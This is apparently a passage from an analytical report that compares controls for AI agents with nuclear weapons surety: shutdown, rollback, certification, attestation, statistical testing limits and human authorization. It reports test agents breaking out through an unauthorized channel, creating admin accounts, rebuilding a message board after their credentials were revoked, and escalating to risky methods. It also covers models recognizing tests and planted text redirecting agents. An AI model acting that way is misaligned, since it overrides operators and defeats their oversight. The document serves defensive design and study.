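A warhead is a single object, whereas an agent's work can spread over many computers. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents in separate test environments used the same unauthorized channel during the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI had revoked agents' credentials and rebuilt the affected service by July 8, but agents set up a new message board on it the same day. Each agent could continue work that others had started, so stopping one would not have ended the attack.

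The later response had to cover much more. On July 20, OpenAI's staff shut down six groups of programs the agents had started, disabled 311 repositories they had used for messages, and removed 22 administrator accounts they had created. By July 23, staff reported that they had shut down everything running on that family of models and locked away its weights. They found and stopped one more version on July 29.

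An operator who wants to disable the network agent completely needs a current list of its running copies, credentials, accounts, scheduled jobs and stored notes. The notes are easy to overlook because they do nothing until another agent reads them. The list is much easier to keep current if the agent can't create accounts or start copies of itself.

### When stopping makes things worse

A permanently inert warhead cannot produce a nuclear explosion, but many agents have no equally obvious safe state. Suppose the network agent finds that one of the base's two gateways is infected. It disconnects that gateway while the other is down for repairs, but the agent's lease expires just before it can bring the second one back. The base is now cut off, although nobody ordered it. A vehicle has the same problem if its steering software stops at highway speed.

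In this case, the agent can stop at any point without cutting off the base if it restores the second gateway before disconnecting the first. Designers can divide longer jobs into short groups of steps, each ending in a state that people can manage. A routine stop would wait for the current group to finish. If an intruder may control the agent, an emergency stop should take effect immediately, because the intruder could keep the group from ever finishing.

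Another option is to limit how long an action's effect lasts. Some routers already return to their previous settings unless an administrator confirms a change within a set time. The right default depends on the machine. An infected laptop should probably stay isolated if nobody responds, while the air traffic control computer should probably reconnect.

An agent also needs an acceptable way to give up. OpenAI names "difficult tasks without a safe exit" as one cause of the July incident. Before the incident, its models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board were among those 198. The agents rarely gave up, and some tried increasingly risky methods. A way out might not have prevented the attack, but operators of the network agent could accept "I could not contain the intruder" as a valid result and have the agent hand the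 problem to a person.

### Which steps can be undone?

If every step were reversible, an operator could stop the agent at any time and undo its work. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) gives three conditions for restoring an earlier state exactly. Someone must have recorded that state in full, the agent or its user must already have the authority to restore it, and no outsider must have seen or acted on the change. Isolating a laptop can meet all three conditions, but sending a classified log to an outside address cannot.

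Waghmare and Sufi sorted 536 tools for agents into five classes by how far their effects can be undone, with 333 in the safest class and 115 in the least recoverable. These ratings are drafts. One author reviewed 148 of them with AI assistance: 75 matched, 67 moved to a less recoverable class and six moved to a more recoverable one. The drafts may therefore be too optimistic, although some of the differences came from unclear definitions.

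Undoing a change can cause new damage. In experiments with files, restoring a saved copy also erased edits that someone else had made after the agent's change. Merging the versions preserved both sets of edits when they were in separate paragraphs, but overlapping edits needed another solution. Similarly, an operator who restored all of a network switch's old settings could wipe out an administrator's repairs. A safer procedure would restore only the setting that the agent changed, and only if nobody had changed it since.

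*AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that returns an agent's files and context to an earlier point while keeping a summary of what went wrong. In tests on 82 engineering tasks with two models, agents using it finished more tasks than they did with the alternatives, which included continuing from the error and starting again. Because the agent decides when to rewind, the system is a way to recover from mistakes, not a control over an untrustworthy agent. It also cannot undo network requests or calls to outside services. This matters little for an agent writing code in its own folder, but nearly everything useful that the network agent does is outside its own files.

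Rollback is still uncommon in agent software. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found any rollback mechanism in only 27 of 435 works, and reversing outside effects was rarer still. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) proposes returning the agent to a saved point, then taking compensating actions, such as reconnecting a machine. *Parallax* (2026) recommends saving the earlier state before any destructive action.

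### A simpler controller in reserve

The Simplex architecture, which *GURU* credits to Sha (2001), is another approach for machines that cannot simply stop. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes its three parts. A high-performance controller normally runs the machine, although nobody can guarantee that it is safe. A simpler controller can bring the machine to a halt or keep it within safe limits. A monitor determines when to switch between them. In a self-driving car, the simpler controller might only be able to slow down and pull over.

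*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) aims to limit the complex controller's authority to conditions in which the safety assumptions still hold, so engineers do not have to prove that the controller itself is safe. But the monitor has to switch to the simple controller while recovery is still possible. If a car needs 50 meters to stop, switching 20 meters before an obstacle is too late.

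Applying the idea to language-model agents is still an open problem, according to *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026). A monitor can track a car's speed and distance because a car usually approaches danger gradually, but an agent may disconnect a gateway with one command. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) therefore places its check before each change to a computer system takes effect. The check can still be wrong, because it must judge what the change means as well as whether a number is within limits.

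The monitor should also check what the system could still do after a command. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) tests both whether a vehicle's next move is safe and whether the vehicle could still reach its remaining checkpoints with the resources it has left. For the network agent, a similar test would reject an isolation command that removed the last route for reconnecting the base.

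A simple fallback for the network agent could keep at least one gateway working, keep isolated machines isolated, refuse to isolate others and call an officer. It would need its own credential so that revoking the agent's keys would not disable it too. Designers could test these few functions much more thoroughly than they could test the agent. However, the fallback would not pursue an intruder, who could keep moving through machines that were still connected until the officer arrived.

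## Can an AI agent be certified to nuclear surety standards?

Engineers could probably certify the policy gate around an AI agent to something like nuclear surety standards, but they could not certify the AI model inside it with current methods. Nuclear certification depends on reading a system's software, working out how the system can fail, and showing that nobody has changed it since the last check. Engineers can do all three for a small gate with fixed rules, but for a large language model they can only check for changes.

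### The four standards

The Department of Defense judges every nuclear weapon system against four standards. Design features, rules and procedures must:

- keep a weapon from producing a nuclear explosion if it is in an accident or a crew jettisons it;
- stop anyone from deliberately arming, launching or releasing a weapon without a valid order;
- stop a weapon from being armed, launched or released by mistake, in normal conditions or in a credible accident;
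- prevent unauthorized access or actions, "by physical or digital means", that could lead to a weapon's loss or unauthorized use.

Until December 2024, the fourth standard called only for adequate security and did not mention digital means. The Department of Defense's *DOD Reissues Nuclear Weapons Systems Surety Program Standards* says the standards had "not substantively changed" since 1960. It explains that replacements for Cold War weapon systems rely more on digital technology, which may bring new vulnerabilities.

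The new wording takes effect only after the department and the armed services revise their own rules, and those revisions seem to be slow. The May 2021 version of the Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon System Safety Program Manual* (2014), which sets out the certification process, has the old fourth standard. An October 2025 copy of *DoD Issuances*, the department's list of current documents, still gave the manual's original 2014 date. A full reissue would have changed that date, but a smaller amendment might not have.

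The standards translate fairly easily to the base-wide cutoff. A crash of the network agent must not cut off the base, nobody may order the cutoff without authority, bad data must not trigger it, and an intruder must not be able to reach the controls. But all four standards cover only what must never happen, so a gate that refused every request would meet them. The organization would need a separate requirement that a valid order gets through in time.

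### How certification works

Before any work with a weapon, a military department must certify everything involved, including the facilities and organizations. Equipment must not expose the weapon to abnormal conditions, send it unintended signals or help anyone send unauthorized ones. For equipment and software, the program manager submits evidence that the item meets the safety criteria. Independent reviewers check the evidence and make a recommendation, and the military department then certifies the item or sends it back.

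A whole weapon system also needs a safety study. The military department convenes a temporary group from the services, Strategic Command, the Defense Threat Reduction Agency and usually the Department of Energy. No member may be directly responsible for designing, developing or producing the system. Such groups examine the design during development and the procedures before the system enters service. Another review follows in the second year of operations, and then at least every five years. An accident or a significant change can prompt a special study.

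These groups watch crews at work, read the system's accident history, and review analyses of how an unauthorized or inadvertent launch might happen. Dissenting members can file minority opinions. If the group finds a hazard, its chair can recommend an immediate halt, and the group must then state what has to happen before work resumes. However, when a system fails to meet the standards, the group may draft rules that let operations continue with a known vulnerability, so certification means that officials have examined and accepted the system's remaining risks.

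The study leads to safety rules for that particular system, which an under secretary of defense approves. A service may add stricter rules but may not change the approved ones on its own. In an emergency, crews may deviate from most of the rules, but they still may not use a weapon without a valid, authenticated order. An organization that gives its network operators an emergency override could likewise list the few rules that the override never suspends.

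Inspectors visit each unit that stores, assembles, maintains or transports nuclear weapons at least every 24 months. Any significant modification to equipment, software, procedures or facilities requires recertification. The Department of Defense defines a significant modification as one that could degrade nuclear surety.

Under that definition, every new version of an AI model would count as significant. An engineer who changes one function in an ordinary program can usually trace which other parts depend on it, but retraining a model adjusts many of its weights at once, and nobody can tell from the new weights which behaviors have changed. If a supplier released a new version every few months, its customers would need recertification each time, whereas a weapon system may go five years between reviews.

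### What the Air Force demands of code

The U.S. Air Force's *Safety Design Criteria for Nuclear Weapon Systems Software* (2020), amended in 2022, contains the most detailed public requirements for nuclear software. The Air Force was working on a new edition in June 2025 and expected to publish it that year, according to its *DAF Weapons Safety Division Re-writes Nuclear Safety Design Criteria* (2025), but the 2020 edition was apparently still current in July 2026.

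The criteria center on critical signals, which are actions or messages that help ready a weapon for use or make it safe again. They define software to include scripts, configuration files and data files that affect what the weapon system does, so an agent's prompts, tool descriptions and model weights would also count.

Software that initiates, validates or could corrupt a critical signal gets the strictest review, called a nuclear safety cross-check analysis. Reviewers check that the software meets its requirements, and they look for sabotage and for anything it does beyond its authorized functions. A less strict review checks only the requirements. Changes that probably don't affect nuclear functions need only a repeat of existing tests, which the developers can run themselves.

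In both kinds of review, reviewers must be managerially, financially and technically independent of the developers and may not belong to the same company. A former reviewer may not join the development team for three years or one release cycle, whichever is longer. Reviewers also keep their methods secret from the developers, and their defect reports must not reveal which procedure found a problem. This secrecy would be even more useful for AI, because a developer who knows the test questions can train a model to pass the test without making it safer.

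The table applies some of the Air Force's criteria to the two main parts of an agent.

| Criterion | Policy gate | AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers can read and audit all the source code | Yes, if the gate is small | No, because nobody can read the weights as instructions |
| Reviewers rebuild the program and compare it bit for bit with the delivered copy | Yes | Rarely practical, because they would have to repeat the training exactly |
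| The parts that send critical signals have a single purpose | Yes | No, because one model reads logs, makes plans and writes commands |
| The software cannot modify its own instructions | Yes | Doubtful if the agent saves notes that steer its later behavior |
| Only permitted changes from one state to another can occur | Yes, designers can list them | No, because nobody can list the model's possible states |
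| Only the certified version goes into service | Yes | Yes, if the operator controls the weights |

Buying a finished model would not avoid these problems. Developers of nuclear software may use commercial or open-source code only if the source is available and they have reviewed it to the level certification requires. Publishing a model's weights would not satisfy this rule, because reviewers could copy and run the model but couldn't trace its decisions line by line.

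The criteria also allow the software to send the final signal to launch or release a weapon only after two distinct human actions, but require that a single action be enough to withdraw consent at any time before launch or release. Messages that make the weapon safe take priority over all others. A similar rule for the cutoff would require two officers to approve it but let either one cancel it until the gateways act.

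### Keeping the model out of the critical path

The U.S. Air Force's criteria suggest a way to avoid certifying the model to the strictest level. Under these criteria, a component affects a critical signal only if it is designed to interpret the signal or could alter it harmfully without the receiver noticing. A converter that passes along an encrypted signal does neither, so the Air Force does not consider it to affect that signal's safety.

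The network agent could have a similarly limited role in the cutoff. It would recommend the action, but the officers' signed approval would go straight from their devices to the controller that commands the gateways. Even if the approval had to pass through the agent's computer, the controller would reject an altered copy.

The model could still mislead the officers with a false recommendation, so certifying the controller would establish only that two officers had approved the cutoff.

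A small device can also reduce how much software has to be reliable. In an example from the Air Force's criteria, the device sits between the main processor and a weapon function. Its only job is to turn the function off if regular "keep alive" messages stop. Reviewers can then examine the device closely and worry less about whether the main software might freeze. A lease on the agent's credentials works in much the same way.

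### Seals and attestation

Certification applies to a particular item in a particular condition. The U.S. Air Force treats some support equipment as certified only while it is unmodified and in its intended operating environment. Some critical components therefore carry tamper seals to protect their certified status in storage and transit.

A 2013 U.S. Air Force instruction, since replaced, describes how the seals worked. Some were wires that ran through a switch, cover or handle and carried a distinctive mark or serial number. Others showed whether someone had activated a component or reached its interior. Only a two-person team could install seals, and the people who stored unused seals could not install them. If a team found a broken seal, the unit had to keep control of the system, investigate, and check the system's integrity before resealing it. Even if someone had broken the seal by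 accident, nobody could rely on the certificate until the check was complete.

The closest equivalent for an AI agent is cryptographic attestation. During certification, reviewers would compute a digest of each file that shapes the agent's behavior: the weights, the standing prompt, the tool descriptions, the harness and the gate's rules. When the agent's computer starts, a protected chip would compute the digests again and sign them with a key the agent cannot reach. The token service would compare them with the certified list and issue tokens only if they all matched. If even one word of the prompt changed, the agent would get no tokens until somebody had explained the change.

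Attestation is more precise than a wire seal because it can identify which file changed, and the system can repeat the check every time it starts. But it covers only what the chip measures. If the agent uses a model on a supplier's servers, the operator has to rely on the supplier to attest to the weights. If a tool runs on someone else's computer, its description can stay the same while its behavior changes.

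The agent's context also changes with every log entry it reads, so nobody can certify its contents in advance. A planted sentence can redirect the agent without altering any of the measured files, so attestation can show that the certified model is running, but not that it is behaving as it did during certification. Saved notes fall in between, because an operator could erase them at the end of each task, or have someone review and fingerprint them before the agent reads them again.

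### What the numerical limits cover

The one-in-a-billion and one-in-a-million limits belong to a longer list from the Department of Defense, which covers premature nuclear detonations caused by malfunctioning parts.

| Situation | Highest permitted chance |
|---|---|
| Warhead before launch, normal conditions | 1 in a billion per lifetime |
| Warhead before launch, abnormal conditions such as a crash or fire | 1 in a million per accident or exposure |
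| Warhead after launch, before the final arming signal | 1 in 10,000 |
| Bomb after the pre-arm signal, with danger to the aircraft that carries it | 1 in 1,000 |

Before they receive the pre-arm signal, bombs have the same limits as warheads. Under a separate limit, if the conventional explosive inside a weapon detonates at any single point, the chance of a nuclear yield greater than four pounds of TNT must not exceed one in a million. The design must achieve this without a safing device.

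The limits are much looser once a weapon is on its way to a target, since by then someone has decided to use it. They also apply only when the weapon has received no input except specified signals, such as those for monitoring. They do not cover how often a person with the right code might misuse a weapon. The standard on deliberate acts has no published number, so there is no nuclear figure against which to certify a network agent that faces an active intruder.

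Weapon designers also know what conditions to plan for, because an official document for each weapon describes what it is expected to encounter from storage to use. In the Department of Defense's examples, normal conditions might include temperatures from minus 180 to 155 degrees Fahrenheit and the shock of a container falling two inches. Abnormal ones include lightning, a fire aboard a ship and a bullet strike. The network agent's conditions include any text an intruder might write, and nobody can specify a range for such text.

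### Why testing cannot establish one in a million

Testing alone cannot realistically show that an agent meets limits this strict. If an agent has a chance *p* of causing a wrongful cutoff in each independent trial, the chance of no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below *p*, testers need enough trials without a failure to bring that chance down to 5%, which takes about 3/*p* trials when *p* is small.

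| Limit to establish | Trials needed without a failure |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | About 3,000 |
| 1 in a million | About 3 million |
| 1 in a billion | About 3 billion |

A single failure raises the requirement to about 4.7/*p* trials, or 4.7 million for a limit of one in a million. If the developers fix the fault by retraining the model, the count starts again from zero.

There might be enough computing power to run the one-in-a-million test. If each simulated attack takes ten minutes, three million trials would take 57 years on one copy of the agent but only three weeks on 1,000 copies. The one-in-a-billion test would take 57 years even on 1,000 copies.

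Making the trials representative is much harder. Testing three million variations on 50 known attacks would reveal little about how the agent would respond to a new kind of attack. An intruder who finds the right sentence could also make a one-in-a-million failure happen every time.

An agent's risk of failure can also add up faster than a warhead's. If the network agent made 500 decisions a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a wrongful cutoff, the chance of at least one in a year would be about 17%. To meet a warhead's limit of one in a billion over a ten-year life, the agent's failure rate per decision would have to be about one in 1.8 quadrillion. It would take more than five quadrillion trials to establish that rate by testing.

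Software engineers faced this problem long before language models. Butler and Finelli pointed out that testing life-critical software to such low failure rates takes impossibly long. At a rate of one failure per billion hours, testers with one machine would wait about 114,000 years on average to see a failure. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by calculating the chance that a run of successes will continue. If testers initially treat every failure rate as equally likely, then after *n* successes the chance that the next *n* trials will also succeed is (*n* + 1)/(2*n* + 1), or about one half, so a million successful trials would give only an even chance of another million.

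### How warheads can meet the limits

Warhead designers don't test a billion warheads either, but rely on physical analysis as well as tests. They can measure the temperature at which a weaklink fails and calculate how much electrical energy a barrier lets through, so part of their evidence also applies to fires that nobody thought to test.

Designers can also divide a strict limit between safeguards. If two barriers each fail once in 1,000 accidents, independently of each other, both will fail in one accident in a million. Testers could establish each barrier's figure with about 3,000 trials, or 6,000 in total, instead of the three million needed to test the combined figure directly. This works only if the barriers are independent, which the 6,000 trials cannot prove. For a warhead, part of the argument for independence comes from physics, because its two stronglinks respond to different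 signals.

An agent's designers can use this method for the controls around the model, for example by pairing the signature check with a separate sensor. The model itself has no equivalent of a melting point. Researchers can study its internal workings, but they have no established way to calculate how often it will make a particular mistake on new text.

### Tests that a model can recognize

Test results are also less reliable if the model can tell it is being tested, because it might then behave better than it would in service. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 data sets, some from tests and others from real use. Given one example of each kind, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would rank the test as more test-like about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people.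 Both models and people recognized tests more easily in transcripts of agents at work.

The study measured whether models recognized tests, not whether they behaved differently as a result, and the models it tested are now old. But it weakens the 3/*n* rule, which assumes that a trial resembles real use in every way that affects the outcome. If a model is careful only when it recognizes a test, three million clean trials are weak evidence of how it will act at other times.

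Like AI agents, crews can recognize an inspection, and inspectors mostly use training weapons. A warhead can't detect that it is being tested. For flight tests, the military uses assemblies that look and operate as much like real weapons as possible but cannot produce a nuclear explosion. The greater danger is that somebody will mistake a real warhead for a test assembly, so technicians inspect tamper-evident seals, look for physical and electrical differences, and measure radiation. At the last practical opportunity before the test, they must confirm that no warhead is present.

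AI testers also need both a realistic test and certainty that nothing real is at stake. The more a simulated network resembles a real one, the harder it is for the model to recognize the test, but the easier it may be for a tester to leave a real connection open. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were in a test. Before each run, someone who did not build the test environment should make a final check that the agent has no route to a real network and no working credentials for one.

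### A safety case for the cutoff

Since no single test can establish that an agent is safe, some AI developers have begun to write safety cases. A safety case is a structured argument, with supporting evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Operators of British nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms have long had to produce them. Developers must state what each piece of evidence is supposed to prove, so a reviewer can challenge a particular step.

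A safety case for the base-wide cutoff would also show which claims depend on the model.

| Claim | Main evidence | Does it depend on the model? |
|---|---|---|
| The gateways disconnect the base only when the controller tells them to | Review of settings, attempts with other credentials | No |
| The controller requires two valid signatures on the exact action | Readable code, independent review, tests with faulty requests | No |
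| The agent cannot obtain the signing keys | Keys exist only on the officers' devices | Slightly, since a more capable model may find a route to them |
| No series of permitted actions has the same effect as the cutoff | Analysis of the network, a live check on the other gateway | Partly, since a more capable model may find a series that designers missed |
| The agent recommends the cutoff only when the base needs it | Tests and its record in service | Entirely |

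The first two claims are suitable for nuclear-style certification because the controller can be small, it does one thing, and reviewers can read all of its code. The last claim may reach a standard such as one error in 1,000 recommendations, which could be good enough if two well-informed officers review each recommendation. Putting both kinds of claim on one certificate would be a mistake, because a reader might assume that the confidence in the controller extended to the model's judgment.

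Separate certificates would also make updates easier. The operator could install a new model without recertifying the controller if nobody had changed the controller or its connections. But reviewers would have to re-examine the claims about the keys and about combinations of permitted actions. They should give the new model a realistic copy of the network, isolated from any real one, and ask it to cut off the base without the officers' approval. Success would reveal a flaw in the controls, but failure would show only that this model had not found one in the time allowed.

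## Can people authorize actions taken at machine speed?

People can authorize fast actions in advance, within limits they have had time to think about, but they cannot carefully approve thousands of them one at a time. Nuclear planners faced a similar problem in the late 1950s, when missiles cut the time for a decision to minutes. They tried several ways of deciding in advance what forces should do, which differed most in what happened when no message arrived.

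### Bombers that turned back

A Soviet attack could destroy American bombers on the ground, but sending them to bomb on a false alarm would start a war. The Air Force therefore separated launch from attack. The State Department's declassified *Memorandum From Chief of Staff, USAF, to the JCS* (1958) describes the plan. Crews would take off on warning and fly toward their targets. At a set point they would turn for home unless they had received a "go" word, so a jammed radio or a destroyed headquarters would stop the attack.

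President Dwight Eisenhower approved this system, called positive control, in 1958. Burr (2001) says in *Launch on Warning*, a collection of declassified records, that the bombers would orbit near the Arctic and wait for orders. But according to the memorandum and a Time report from the period, *The Safety Catch On the Deterrent*, they would turn back automatically.

In tests, 95% of the aircraft received the "go" word. In a real war, the other 5% would have flown home, because silence counted as an order to stop.

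Positive control works only if someone can recall the weapon, and nobody can recall a ballistic missile. In 1960, planners at the National Security Council doubted that the United States should launch missiles based on a warning system alone. Burr describes a later false alarm of 2,200 Soviet missiles, which happened because someone had loaded an exercise tape into a warning computer. If the United States had launched bombers in response, it could have recalled them.

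### Authority given in advance

Eisenhower also prepared for an attack that cut him off from his forces. He gave a few top commanders advance authority to use nuclear weapons in certain emergencies, an arrangement known as pre-delegation (declassified records edited by Burr, 2001). The instructions listed the attacks that could justify a nuclear response, such as missiles from a submarine or a major assault on large American forces abroad. The authority lasted only until a commander could reach the President or whoever was acting for him.

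Eisenhower himself tightened the wording of the instructions so that nobody could assume the authority "through accident or misinformation". Even so, they mostly did not distinguish between nuclear and conventional attacks, so the commander in Europe could have answered a conventional invasion of West Germany with nuclear weapons.

The State Department's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic*, much of which is still classified, told one commander to try every available means of communication. If he established that communication was impossible, he could assume that an attack on the United States had occurred. Bombers under positive control turned back if they heard nothing, but under this memorandum silence could help justify a nuclear strike. An enemy or a large technical failure could cut communications and so help create the conditions for using the commander's authority.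 An AI agent should therefore never gain authority because it has lost contact with its operators.

Kennedy and Johnson apparently kept the instructions in force. The Los Angeles Times' *Ike Delegated Approval for Nuclear Strike, Files Show* cites unnamed sources who said in 1998 that some elements of them still existed.

### Perimeter

The Soviet Union developed a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, in case an attack killed its leaders. According to Valery Yarynich, one of its developers, a senior official would switch it on in a crisis. It would then use sensors to monitor for nuclear explosions and check whether its links to the General Staff still worked. If it detected explosions and the links had failed, launch authority would pass to officers on duty in a deep bunker. They could fire command rockets that would transmit launch orders to missiles across the country.

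Former Soviet officials disagree about how automatic Perimeter was and even whether it entered service. One general described a system that would launch every missile without human action. An adviser to the Communist Party's leadership said people had to activate it, and a missile engineer said commanders had rejected the automatic design. According to most of the more recent accounts, a human crew makes the final decision. A Russian commander confirmed in 2011 that Perimeter was operational, but that does not establish how it works.

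Yarynich also thought the system could prevent hasty decisions. A leader who received a doubtful warning could switch it on and wait, confident that retaliation would follow if the attack was real. Granting authority in advance can therefore give leaders more time.

### How many reviewers?

Suppose an armed service runs 1,000 agents, each agent makes two consequential requests an hour, and a careful review takes three minutes. Each hour's 2,000 requests take 6,000 minutes to review, so the service needs 100 reviewers on duty at all times, or 200 under a two-person rule. Filling one seat around the clock takes 4.2 people working 40 hours a week (168 ÷ 40), so the service would have to employ about 420 reviewers, or 840 for pairs, before allowing for leave and training.

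These figures assume that requests arrive evenly, but an attack would make many agents send requests at once. If requests rose tenfold for an hour, to 20,000, 100 reviewers would get through 2,000 of them. Clearing the other 18,000 would take nine more hours, even if no new requests came in.

Armed forces also adopt AI partly to use fewer people. *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that an AI targeting system used by twenty people in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps performed comparably to a 2003 targeting cell that had needed over 2,000 support staff.

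Standing authority is advance permission to act within stated limits, without a new approval for each act. If it covered 99% of the agents' requests, the remaining 20 an hour would need one reviewer, or two under a two-person rule.

### What reviewers catch

Having enough reviewers does little good if they approve nearly everything. Claude Code, an AI agent that writes and runs code, can ask the user for permission before it acts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests, while an earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reported 93%. A high approval rate proves little by itself, because most requests are probably harmless.

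In a controlled study, a research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and, partway through each session, replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. A classifier, an AI model that judges each action before it runs, blocked 89% of the same commands.

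A second tester would not have helped much. If two people each catch 13.6% of dangerous commands independently, together they catch about 25% (1 − 0.864²). If each catches 5%, the later rate, together they catch about 10%.

The testers in the study would also have added little to the classifier. It allowed 116 of the dangerous commands, and the testers caught six of those, or about 5%, well below their overall rate. Commands that the classifier missed seem to have been harder for people to recognize too.

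Anthropic sells Claude Code and published the study to support replacing permission requests with the classifier. The testers were also not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than an officer deciding whether to cut off a base. Still, the decline over a session is a warning for any job that consists mainly of approving requests. The simulated approver that Kodathala and colleagues tested also got worse as requests accumulated.

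Users have also found ways to avoid the approval requests. By June 2026, about half of people who used Claude Code from the command line had written a rule that approved some commands automatically, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. In effect, these users had granted standing authority with no budget or end date.

When Claude Code presented a plan for approval, users rejected it 39% of the time, compared with 3% for single actions. Some probably just preferred a different approach, but the gap suggests that people pay more attention when they judge a whole course of action. If so, officers may review one grant of standing authority more carefully than the hundreds of steps it covers.

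### The Patriot shootdowns

Patriot is a ground-based system for shooting down aircraft and missiles. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing three airmen. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) draws on more than 35 years of work with the system as a psychologist. An operator must authorize each shot in semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode the system fires unless an operator stops it.

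The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) explains the first shootdown. As the Tornado descended toward its base, its flight path matched the Patriot battery's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar. The aircraft's friend-or-foe equipment did not answer the battery's signal because of a fault the airmen did not know about. The crew of the battery had about a minute to decide, and they fired in self-defense, as the rules of engagement allowed.

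In effect, the crew had standing authority to fire, but the definition of a target was too broad. The battery's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and the British inquiry thought they should have been based on the known threat from Iraq. It also found that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft.

As a safeguard, commanders then had batteries keep their launchers on standby, so the system could not fire until someone switched them to ready. Later, interference made the radar report a ballistic missile that did not exist. An officer ordered the launchers to ready, intending only to prepare to fire. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the system fired at the false target and the missile hit the F-18. An order to prepare the base-wide cutoff should therefore never be able to activate it.

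The Defense Science Board (2005) counted nine engagements of enemy missiles in a month when coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. The two shootdowns of friendly aircraft were 18% of the 11 engagements, a rate that the U.S. Army Research Laboratory called unacceptable, but only about one in 20,000 friendly flights was shot down. When almost everything on the radar is friendly, even a very low error rate can produce a large share of wrong shots. The same applies to a network agent if nearly all the activity it monitors is harmless.

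The board wanted operators to have more control over Patriot, but Hawley doubts that people can reliably supervise a system that almost never needs them. A general told Hawley's laboratory that the job was "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

### Too much trust and too little

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on an automated system, either by following its bad advice or by failing to act because it gave no alert. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject such a system's advice even when it is more reliable than one's own judgment. Kahn and colleagues give the USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, as an example of algorithm aversion. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected the result.

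Recent experiments suggest that military training can reduce automation bias. In a May 2025 experiment, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, tried to identify a target, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. Kahn and colleagues compared them with 702 members of the public from nine countries who had done the same task. Defense One (2026) reported that cadets were less than half as likely as the public to trust mistaken advice from the AI. However, the survey took a median of 12 minutes, so it is weak evidence of how an officer would perform late in a night shift.

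*Black Box Warfare* (2026), quoted by Schneier (2026) in *AI for Military Support*, found the opposite problem when it tested a close copy of a real AI targeting aid on 2,015 Israeli military personnel. They were inclined to distrust its recommendations, especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage. When the system explained its recommendations, they distrusted it less and evaluated it more thoughtfully.

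These results suggest that the people who approve agents' actions could be both too permissive and too cautious. Officers might approve routine isolations without thinking, yet refuse a necessary cutoff because its consequences are serious. Making the agent more accurate may not solve this, since earlier research that Kahn and colleagues cite found more automation bias when the system was consistently accurate.

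A second officer is also less useful if the two stop talking. The Modern War Institute's *When AI Is Wrong, Will Our Leaders Know* describes an experiment in which flight crews given wrong automated cues made the mistake those cues suggested more often than crews using paper checklists did. The crews with automated cues also talked less before deciding. For the cutoff, each officer should reach a judgment separately before seeing the agent's recommendation or the other officer's answer.

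### A grant for the network agent

A grant of standing authority should state its mission, targets, area, time, permitted effects and budget, and the conditions that end it. The table gives an example for the agent that defends a base with 400 machines. Only the base-wide cutoff is reserved for people.

| Term | What the grant says |
|---|---|
| Mission | Find and contain intruders |
| Targets | Machines in the base's inventory, except those that run the agent's own controls and logs |
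| Area | The base's own network, with no action on anyone else's |
| Time | One 12-hour shift |
| Permitted effects | Isolate a machine, but a gateway or critical computer only while its backup works; slow the outside links to a tenth of normal speed for up to 15 minutes |
| Budget | Five isolations an hour, or 40 if a sensor outside the agent's control reports an attack; two slowdowns a shift |
| Ends when | The shift ends, an officer revokes it, logging fails, the gate refuses three requests in a row, or the agent has had no contact with its operators for 30 minutes |
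| Reserved for people | Cutting off the base by any command or combination of commands |

The token service and the policy gate would enforce these terms, and the cutoff would still need two officers' signatures.

The grant names each permitted action because a mission is too vague to serve as permission. When Anthropic tested an earlier version of its classifier on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone too far, the classifier missed 17% of them. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as permitted by the user. For example, a request to "clean up" some work does not clearly allow an agent to overwrite its history. An instruction to "contain the intruder" is just as easy to misread.

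The rule about lost contact follows positive control, since the agent eventually loses its authority if contact isn't restored. The 30-minute allowance is a compromise. Without it, an intruder could disarm the agent by briefly cutting off contact, which is also the risk with a very short lease. When the grant ends, the simpler fallback controller takes over.

The higher budget is more like pre-delegation, because an event unlocks it. An intruder might trigger the sensor deliberately, but even then the agent could isolate only a tenth of the base's machines in an hour.

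### Is the hurry necessary?

Some defenses don't work if they have to wait for a person. Hawley opposed using Patriot's automatic mode against aircraft, but he accepts that ballistic missile engagements are too fast and complex for people to direct each step. After the F-18 was lost, the Air Force barred Patriot batteries from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defense. An incoming ballistic missile often left too little time to get permission. Hawley writes that the decision "took Patriot out of the fight", and that the coalition was lucky to face no more missiles.

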